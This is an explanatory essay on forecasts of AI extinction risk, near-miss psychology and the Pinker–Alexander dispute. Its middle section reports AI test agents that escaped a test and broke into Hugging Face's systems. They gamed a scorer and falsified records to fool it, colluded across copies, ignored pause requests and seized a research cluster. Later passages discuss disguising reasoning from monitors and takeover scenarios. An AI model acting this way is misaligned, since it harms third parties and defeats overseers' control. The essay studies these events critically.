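The institute found few differences in forecasts for the next few years between the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. Karger suggests that the short-range questions may cover only the beginning of a curve, where slow and explosive growth are still hard to tell apart. The answers to the long-range questions also depend on how governments respond and how companies use the technology, and test scores contain almost no information about either.

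Small probabilities are also hard to check against events. If humanity survives until 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance will have a Brier penalty of 0.000014, and one who gave it 3% will have a penalty of 0.0009. Both scores are practically perfect, although the second forecaster thought the danger was about eight times as great. There is only one question about extinction by AI. With 100 separate dangers of the same kind, the difference would begin to show, because the chance of at least one happening would be 95% if each had a 3% chance and 32% if each had a 0.38% chance.

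People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public put extinction by AI this century at 2%. The institute then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and their median answer fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When it left out the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have picked whatever number seemed to mean "very unlikely". By 2024 the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and might change their answers less.

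### Why the experts are more worried

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Asteroids and other natural dangers have a historical record, and superforecasters and experts both put the chance of extinction from these causes this century at about 0.004%. No past technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so a forecaster who bases an AI forecast on past technologies will start from a very low number. Experts who start from an argument about what an AI far more capable than humans would do can easily arrive at a higher number.

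On this explanation, the superforecasters' low estimates come partly from a habit of doubting dramatic change. Most dramatic changes don't happen within a year or two, so this habit helps in tournaments, as the no-change rule did. It would also make forecasters slow to see a real break with the past, and the superforecasters' results on AI fit this. But it doesn't follow that the experts' argument is right.

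In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy argues for trusting the superforecasters. He asked whether faster science would do more harm than good by making engineered diseases possible. His answer depended heavily on which group he believed, because the experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction from engineered diseases about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. He gave the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right.

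He argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to spend their careers studying them. They may not learn from their work that they are too pessimistic, whereas superforecasters lose points for being too optimistic. As evidence of general pessimism, he notes that the third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has nothing to do with asteroids, so temperament probably affected participants' forecasts about both.

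That is good evidence about individuals, but it explains less about the two groups. If experts were gloomier in general, their median forecast for extinction by natural causes should have been higher too, but it was almost the same as the superforecasters'. Experts may also have become worried by studying the subject, rather than choosing it because they were already worried. The sample does look unusual, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement give priority to existential risk. But selection may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger recalls that three superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the dangers weren't real, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on those dangers to join.

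Since Clancy made his point about feedback in May 2024, superforecasters have had some feedback about AI, which showed that they had underestimated its abilities. That feedback did not cover harm, so it does not show that their estimates of the danger were too low.

Clancy also relies on how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Among superforecasters, the fifth who did this best gave a median estimate of 0.4% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. He thinks the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better. But Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts together. People who assume that everyone else thinks as they do will also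 score well if their opinion is common, and low estimates were common in this tournament.

There is little direct evidence about the experts' record. Clancy found a study in which specialists had estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and there seems to have been one. The specialists may have been too pessimistic, but a difference of one or two attacks could easily be due to chance.

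### When concerned people and sceptics talked for longer

The tournament covered so many subjects that few people could argue about AI in depth, so the institute brought together 22 people for a later study of AI alone. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments, but their views had hardly moved closer.

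The organizers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. They asked each group how likely a given event was and how it would change their estimate. Learning the answer to the best question they found would close only about one point of the 25-point gap on average.

One possible event was an independent evaluator concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. For their beliefs to be consistent, the present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If x is their estimate in the case where nothing happens, then

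0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x,

so x is about 0.09%. In the outcome they think almost certain, they would barely change their minds. Surprising evidence could still persuade them, but they do not expect to see it.

The groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by then AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction but also disasters that killed half of humanity and left people much worse off, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Even so, many of the sceptics seem to think the danger is real but distant, rather than one that people will certainly deal with.

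### Are the numbers worth having?

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, doubts that such forecasts mean much. Quoted in the Irish Times, she compares the tournament's forecasts with those of nine expert forecasters who in 2023 put the chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. She also worries that frightened people will hand power to whoever promises them safety.

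The nine forecasters' question covered another century, so part of the difference may not be disagreement. Most of Véliz's point still holds. When careful people who have read the same arguments still differ by a factor of eight, or of 250, their estimates mostly reflect the people who gave them. But the estimates aren't necessarily equally bad. The gap shows that at least one group is far from the truth, and Karger adds that both may be, since the truth need not lie between their estimates.

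He recommends testing a decision with each group's forecasts to see whether the answer changes. In Clancy's work, the benefits of faster science outweighed the expected deaths under either group's forecasts as long as he left out extinction. When he included it, the answer could depend on which group he believed and how much he valued the distant future.

The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they imagined spending $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these threats, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was getting too little at the time.

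## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a warning read in opposite ways

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI named events that would make them more worried, but thought them very unlikely to happen before 2030. A real incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, escaped from a test that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody is reported to have died, and people drew opposite lessons from the incident. Psychologists had already studied how people judge a danger after an event that could have ended much worse.

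### When luck looks like competence

A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but, by chance, did not. PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Depending on the version of the story, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The lucky manager was rated about the same as the successful one and significantly better than the one whose mission failed.

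In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people form the feeling by association but estimate the probability by following rules, so one can change without the other.

In 2011, the same researchers and Matthew Cronin found a similar effect with hurricanes. According to ASIS International (2011), they asked about 100 MBA students and other participants whether to buy flood insurance for a new house near the coast. One group heard nothing about earlier storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and a third heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Newswise reports that members of the public and professional risk experts both took fewer precautions if they knew about near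 misses.

Near misses don't always have this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied a Caribbean cruise, an oil rig in the path of a storm and a household facing a hurricane. They distinguish a resilient near miss, which people see as a disaster that did not occur and which makes them careless, from a vulnerable one, which people see as a disaster that almost occurred and which can lead them to act. Many events fit both descriptions. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the city is safe or that it was lucky.

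Even a vulnerable near miss may do little more than prevent complacency. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, summarizes the research as showing that people who hear about one take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) add that a near miss without visible damage makes people more optimistic in general, which partly explains why they protect themselves less.

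It can be reasonable to find a near miss reassuring. Sandman imagines workers who have often almost blown up a tank. If they know that one in 100 near misses ends in an explosion, an increase in near misses is a warning. If they don't know the ratio, each harmless event is some evidence that explosions are rare. Nobody knows the ratio for AI incidents, and it may change as the systems become more capable. A handful of harmless incidents can't rule out a disaster, just as Hertwig's students sampled too few outcomes to see the rare ones.

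### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. To measure their full abilities, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

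On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for each other. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

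The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Agents that had already obtained answers by cheating expected an automated scorer to reject those answers, so they looked for clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's data. OpenAI's own account puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. OpenAI also disclosed that its scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get around, so the intrusion gained them no points.

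OpenAI did not trace the intrusion until it was over. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they linked them to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, says that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, which conflicts with OpenAI's account. In either version, more than a week passed after the break-in before anyone discovered who was responsible.

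By then the activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues say this was because the agents had not found what they were looking for and many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified. But other agents continued inside OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster before staff began shutting down the tests on 19 July.

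There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, staff repaired it and restarted the tests. This looks like the pattern Dillon and Tinsley describe, where an organization sees a harmless failure, fixes the immediate fault and carries on. But OpenAI says the people who led the repair did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, so poor communication may explain more than a false sense of safety does. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA that found people recognize more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

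Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could remove non-public information from their report. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents in the intrusion would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

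### Three expectations that failed

Most people would expect a test to stay contained. OpenAI seems to have expected this too, since it used automated monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

People also tend to assume that serious harm requires malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents wrote that what they were doing was outside their task or unethical but joined in anyway, while a few refused. One stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued after another agent messaged it to go ahead. Breaking into Hugging Face was a means to a better test score, much as the machine in Bostrom's example destroys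 its surroundings to solve a mathematical problem, though on a far smaller scale.

The agents also defied a third expectation, that separate programs would act separately. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. About 95% of them ran on the same internal model. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan says that the thousand agents were really one program running many times, not a gang of conspirators. That makes the cooperation less mysterious, but it also means that a company can't count on some copies to restrain the others, since whatever leads one copy to join in may lead hundreds to do the same. In the busiest period, over 90% of the agents using the message board quickly joined the intrusion.

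Nobody surveyed people about these expectations beforehand, so we don't know how many people held them. Specialists had warned for years that a system could do harm without malice. Anyone who now thinks the incident was predictable may be judging with hindsight, like the people who found the city negligent once they knew about the flood.

Other reassuring expectations held. People stopped the agents once they found them, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, although the agents took some private data from Hugging Face. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that tried to falsify records of their actions did so to fool the scorer, not people.

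OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls in its public version of ChatGPT could make this kind of behaviour more than 100 times rarer on the same test. This result is encouraging for present systems, although it comes from the company whose safeguards were in question. OpenAI's monitors also work partly by reading models' written reasoning, which these agents do not seem to have tried to disguise. A superintelligent system might know about such monitors and disguise its reasoning, so catching these agents would be weak evidence that the same method could catch it.

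### Slow down, or test more carefully?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, wrote in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning people get. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to increase their models' abilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He cited the incident as one reason in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His other reason, the blog Noahpinion reports, was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human help.

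Kaplan blames the way OpenAI ran the test. He says the company removed the safety controls, as someone might cut a car's brake line to see what happens, and then put the models in a badly designed environment. He calls this "incompetence and negligence", and thinks that dramatic talk of agents breaking out distracts from the people responsible. He thinks AI can do a lot of damage, but he finds the danger to humanity's existence about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow, and calls it "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films.

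Near-miss research does not show that either man is wrong. Amodei treats the incident as a sign of vulnerability, which is what safety trainers usually hope people will do. Kaplan finds it much less alarming, but he still judges OpenAI's managers harshly even though the damage was limited. He therefore avoids the mistake of Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who rated a lucky manager as highly as a successful one. The research is a better warning for someone who feels safer on hearing that nobody was hurt and doesn't ask why. Nobody was hurt partly because many agents' runs happened to end and because the agents were after a test score.

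It isn't clear that the intrusion was a near miss. The agents got in, so the computer crime actually happened. It was a near miss for something worse only if something worse had a real chance of happening, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that these agents came close to killing anyone. People who call it a warning about extinction are therefore extrapolating from weaker systems to stronger ones, and the incident alone can't justify that.

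Kaplan's explanation is also less reassuring than he makes it sound. A farmer is at fault for leaving a gate open, but whether the animals leave also depends on them. In this case barriers were in place, and the agents found weaknesses in them that nobody had known about. More importantly, the argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not assume that companies will be careful. If a leading company can miss warning signs for weeks while testing a system it can still switch off, negligence is part of the risk.

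Amodei's conclusion needs more support too. OpenAI already had monitors that could have raised the alarm, and using them on these tests would not have required slower progress. It has since made such monitoring compulsory for its more capable models during training and testing with access to tools. It also paused some training, which suggests that the company saw the incident as a sign of vulnerability. To justify a general slowdown, Amodei has to show that companies working at their present speed will keep leaving such gaps, or that the next gaps will be harder to close.

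### How much should one incident change a person's mind?

Evidence supports a belief to the extent that it was more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Let L be the hypothesis that AI poses a large danger to humanity's survival, S the hypothesis that the danger is small, and E an incident like the one in July. Bayes's theorem gives

P(L | E) / P(S | E) = P(L) / P(S) × P(E | L) / P(E | S).

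The table shows how the incident changes the estimates of three people who all gave L a probability of 10% before July. They agree that such an incident was 60% likely if the danger is large, but disagree about how likely it was if the danger is small. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| View of the incident | Likelihood if danger is large | Likelihood if danger is small | Probability of large danger afterwards |
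|---|---|---|---|
| Bad testing would cause it either way | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Somewhat surprising if danger is small | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Very surprising if danger is small | 60% | 6% | 53% |

In the second row, for example, the odds start at 1 to 9. The incident was twice as likely if the danger is large, so the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%.

Kaplan's argument belongs in the first row. If powerful software and careless testing are enough to explain the intrusion, it is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Someone who had been confident that agents would stay inside a test unless they were dangerous belongs nearer the third row, and should now be much more worried. They therefore disagree mostly about how often such incidents would happen if AI were not a threat to humanity. This would be easier to settle if people had written down their answers before July.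 Now sceptics and worried people can both easily say that the intrusion was bound to happen, whether because companies are careless or because the systems are dangerous.

The limited damage is also evidence. Suppose that, given such an incident, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 99% if the danger is small and 90% if it is large. The person in the second row should then lower their probability that the danger is large from 18% to about 17%. The change is small because even people who fear superintelligence would mostly expect today's systems not to cause a catastrophe. Someone who feels much safer because nobody died is giving that fact too much weight.

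Singal reports a steady stream of stories since then about other intrusions, most of them by OpenAI's models. These later incidents are weaker evidence than the first, because similar models with similar training can fail repeatedly for the same reason. Once the first incident is known, the others are less surprising under either hypothesis. The person in the second row would therefore be wrong to double the odds for each of five incidents, which would raise 10% to 78%. An intrusion that got past the new safeguards would be stronger evidence, because Kaplan's explanation, that OpenAI had removed the models' restraints, would no longer apply.

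## The Pinker–Alexander dispute of 2026: is the fear itself the error?

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. His resignation brought the subject of AI and extinction to people who had never followed it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the programme.

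In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that others had already said much the same. Noahpinion lists several earlier resignations, including Hinton's from Google and Kokotajlo's from OpenAI, and guesses that people listened this time because AI had just solved a famous mathematical problem, or because of the July intrusion. Either would be a reason to think AI had become more capable. But people may also have been reacting to a frightening story, and psychologists know a good deal about which dangers people fear too much.

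### The case that people fear AI too much

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic described what makes a danger frightening. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people exposed to them could control them. People tended to rate the hazards they considered uncontrollable as catastrophic, fatal and unfair too, a combination Slovic called dread risk. He called a hazard an unknown risk if it was new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

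Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 technologies and activities. Experts ranked it 20th because their ratings mostly followed annual deaths. A superintelligent system would score high on dread and unfamiliarity, so people would probably fear it even if it were harmless.

Fear of this kind can itself cause deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year.

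Slovic, however, thought the public's fears were partly reasonable. A yearly death toll leaves out disasters that have not happened yet, and it is sensible to worry more about a danger that nobody can control. He also noted that a small accident can reasonably cause great alarm if it involves an unfamiliar technology. A train crash teaches people little about trains, whereas the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths, suggested that engineers understood reactors less well than they had claimed. The public reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion might be sensible for the same reason.

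In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another source of exaggerated fear, which he called probability neglect. People with strong feelings about an outcome think about how bad it would be and ignore how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had found an example the year before, when they asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock. When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the median price rose from $1 to $18 for avoiding the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for avoiding the shock.

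Someone who feels about extinction as those students felt about the shock will be almost as alarmed by a 0.1% chance as by Hubinger's 10%. But that doesn't make the alarm excessive. Even a 0.1% chance of eight billion deaths is eight million expected deaths, so the mistake might be feeling too little alarm at 10% rather than too much at 0.1%. People can also treat a small probability as zero.

Adding detail to a story about a danger can make the story seem more likely even though it makes it less likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations, and gave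 0.47%. Every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations end, so the longer story can't be more probable. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes an ending of *AI 2027* that is much more detailed. An AI fills the prairies with factories for three months, releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed in mid-2030, lets them infect almost everyone, activates them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. If each of these five details had a 50% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the whole story would have a probability of about 3%. A reader who finds it convincing because it is so specific has made the forecasters' mistake.

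Yet the fear of extinction from AI doesn't depend on that particular story. The total risk combines all the ways extinction could happen, including ways nobody has thought of, so it must be higher than the probability of any one of them. Reassuring stories are open to the same criticism, because people noticing a hostile system early, agreeing that it is dangerous and switching it off in time also requires several things to go right.

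AI researchers may have committed the conjunction fallacy themselves. Noahpinion cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, in which the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. The median was 10% when the question asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which is just one of the ways AI could cause them. Random subsets of the researchers answered each version, so the difference might partly be due to chance.

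Fiction provides vivid examples where history has none. Prospect argues that a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines prepared people to believe Coxon, and that technology companies have exploited it by presenting themselves as geniuses whose inventions are too powerful to understand. Journalists then assumed that people who build AI must know best. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was a good witness to what people there believed, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

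People have often predicted disasters that didn't happen. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The writer Andrew Doyle recalls the ecologist Guy McPherson's prediction that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Doyle argues that people have heard so many such predictions that they may wrongly dismiss warnings about AI.

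How much a failed prediction counts against later ones depends on how confident it was. Imagine ten independent forecasts of human extinction by dates now past. If each forecaster had correctly given extinction a 90% chance, the probability of humanity surviving all ten dates would be one in ten billion. If each had correctly given it a 20% chance, the probability would be about 11% (0.8^10). Ten failures would therefore discredit forecasters like McPherson, but they would be only moderate evidence against those who give a 20% chance. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, argues similarly, without the arithmetic, that past mistakes can't justify dismissing every new worry, and that one can make a careful case for preparing against AI while accepting that the risk is small.

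### A challenge, a letter and a reply

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued for years that people are too gloomy about the future. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he included AI among the dangers he thought writers had exaggerated. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. On 20 September 2026, he challenged Pinker to a public debate.

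Pinker declined to debate. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) calls such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward clever insults and reduce a complicated subject to two sides. Pinker set out his arguments in the letter instead, and Alexander answered them soon afterwards. On 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply. He opened it with the extinction scene from *AI 2027* and joked that 2027, the year the scenario's writers had called most likely, was only about six weeks away. But the killing in that scene takes place in 2030, and the writers had given 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI with general human abilities.

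### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and then to a machine that knows everything. He considers any intelligent system "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others". If so, asking what ten times as much intelligence would do is like asking what ten times as much tool would do, even though making a hammer bigger doesn't make it better at cutting wood.

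Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below human ability.

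Alexander also criticizes Pinker's record. In 2022 the two men joined a long email discussion about GPT-3. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the model's blunders impressed Pinker and Marcus more than its abilities did, and Aaronson and Alexander had the opposite reaction. Marcus had found that early models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and they did. He says that in 2023 Pinker still doubted AI would improve exponentially, after noticing that it couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon.

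Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a report on his letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家. His theory, as he applied it, failed, since he had taken particular blunders as signs of what the method could not do. This failure does not show that he is wrong about extinction, which is a different question.

Alexander's second line of evidence is that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a single factor called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, in primates and across species. Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering.

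If one factor explains 80% of the variation in a test's scores, predicting a model's score from its general level alone gives errors about 45% as large (the square root of the remaining 20%) as guessing the average for every model. Such predictions are useful but far from exact. A program's overall strength can also hide a particular weakness that matters a great deal, as with the Go program KataGo. Species, too, have abilities that their general intelligence would not predict. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird related to crows, remembers thousands of places where it has buried seeds.

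Test scores may also be correlated because developers train each new generation of models with more computing power and on more data about almost everything. This would raise many scores together even if the models used a different mechanism for each test. Pinker could therefore accept the correlation and keep his view of how minds work. But Alexander's argument needs only the correlation, because a system that improves at every task becomes a more capable opponent whether it has one general ability or many separate ones.

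Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* takes Pinker's kind of objection further, using Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast as an example. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and expected AI with general human abilities by 2027. A ranking like this can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't show the gaps between runners. Forecasters who extend a line to predict when AI will pass people need a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of intelligence, and the essay argues that nobody has shown that such a scale exists. This doesn't undermine Alexander's basic argument, which depends only on the ranking. He does speculate that one law might connect the number of neurons in an animal's brain with the size of an AI model, but he says Pinker need not accept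 it.

Alexander's best-known reply is a joke he borrows from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. They pretended to prove that no machine could be larger than a person, because size has no single meaning. A snake is long but low, and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. Yet a cruise ship is obviously larger than a person. Alexander argues that a word can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones.

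The joke does refute the claim that superhuman intelligence is a meaningless idea. A ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, and a system that beat the best humans at nearly every intellectual task would be more intelligent in the same uncontroversial sense. But a ship can't climb stairs, so its size doesn't determine what it can do in a particular place. Similarly, a system's general superiority would not determine whether it could defeat people who controlled its electricity.

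Alexander also admits that today's AI is "spiky", meaning much better than people at some things and worse at others. He expects that if progress continues, even its weakest abilities will eventually exceed people's. He may be right, but the danger could come before or after that point. A system might do great harm with a few superhuman skills, such as hacking and persuasion, or it might be unable to take control because it still lacked one skill. Both sceptics and people worried about AI can use Pinker's view of intelligence as a set of separate mechanisms to ask which abilities a takeover would need.

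### Would an intelligent system want power?

Pinker also thinks that frightening AI scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. People often have both, but evolution gave them that desire, and a machine need not share it. His main target is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and uses everything, including human bodies, as raw material. He argues that such a machine would have to pursue one goal insanely. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote that it would also have to be brilliant enough to outwit everyone but too stupid to realize that nobody wanted this.

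Pinker is right that intelligence does not bring a wish to rule. But as Singal notes, people who fear AI have long argued that it could do harm without malice. The machine in the story removes people only because they are in its way.

The claim that such a machine must be stupid is weaker. It could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does with his victims. In July, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was unethical or outside their task and then joined in, so misunderstanding can't explain what they did.

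Pinker's objection still counts against the paperclip story as a description of present AI. Developers do not give a language model one simple goal to maximize. They train it on human writing, then on many kinds of tasks. The agents' behaviour also became far rarer when OpenAI used the instructions and controls in its public version of ChatGPT. The remaining dispute is whether such training will reliably produce systems that do what people intend even when they are powerful enough to do otherwise. That question cannot be settled by defining intelligence or by explaining how human ambition evolved.

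He also makes a concession in his letter that matters more here than the one about language models. IT之家 reports that he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. In 2018 he had written that AI would be like other technologies, which engineers develop gradually, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. This was one of his main reasons for calm. If companies are reckless, he needs another reason to expect them to find and correct a dangerous fault in time. The July agents escaped during a test, so even testing can be dangerous.

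### What a system cannot learn by thinking

Pinker's argument is stronger when he says that an intelligent system can know only what it can learn by observation and experiment. The machine in Sam Harris's talk could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. But if a drug takes two years to show its effects, the machine must still wait two years to observe them. It might choose better experiments, run many at once, or find the answer in existing results, but it could not work out every fact about the world from first principles.

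Some things remain hard to predict even with excellent observations. AI Impacts, whose researchers calculated how soon a pinball's path becomes unpredictable, discusses this in an essay called *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Suppose the initial error is e, it doubles every d days, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches E. The forecast is then useful for

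T = d × log₂(E/e)

days. If the error doubles every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds about ten doublings, or 20 days. Making them another thousand times more accurate adds only another 20 days. A system could be enormously better at measurement than people and see only a few weeks further ahead. This is an example of diminishing returns to intelligence, the subject of an article that led to the email exchange published by Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

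The limit makes stories in which an AI foresees everything less plausible. The plan in *AI 2027* depends on a dozen new diseases infecting almost everyone without causing symptoms. Nobody could be sure how a new disease would behave in billions of people without releasing it, and after that any mistake would alert the survivors. An AI might test parts of the plan in secret, but the tests would take time and could expose the plan.

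Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring and correcting the temperature, without forecasting the weather. An AI could similarly adjust its plans as events unfolded. It would also only need to predict events better than its opponents did. A chess engine can't foresee a whole game, yet it beats every human player. So Pinker's argument rules out omniscience, which Alexander never claimed, and makes a quick, flawless takeover less likely. A slower takeover, in which the system learned from its mistakes, would face the same limits but could still succeed.

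### What fear does, and what changes it

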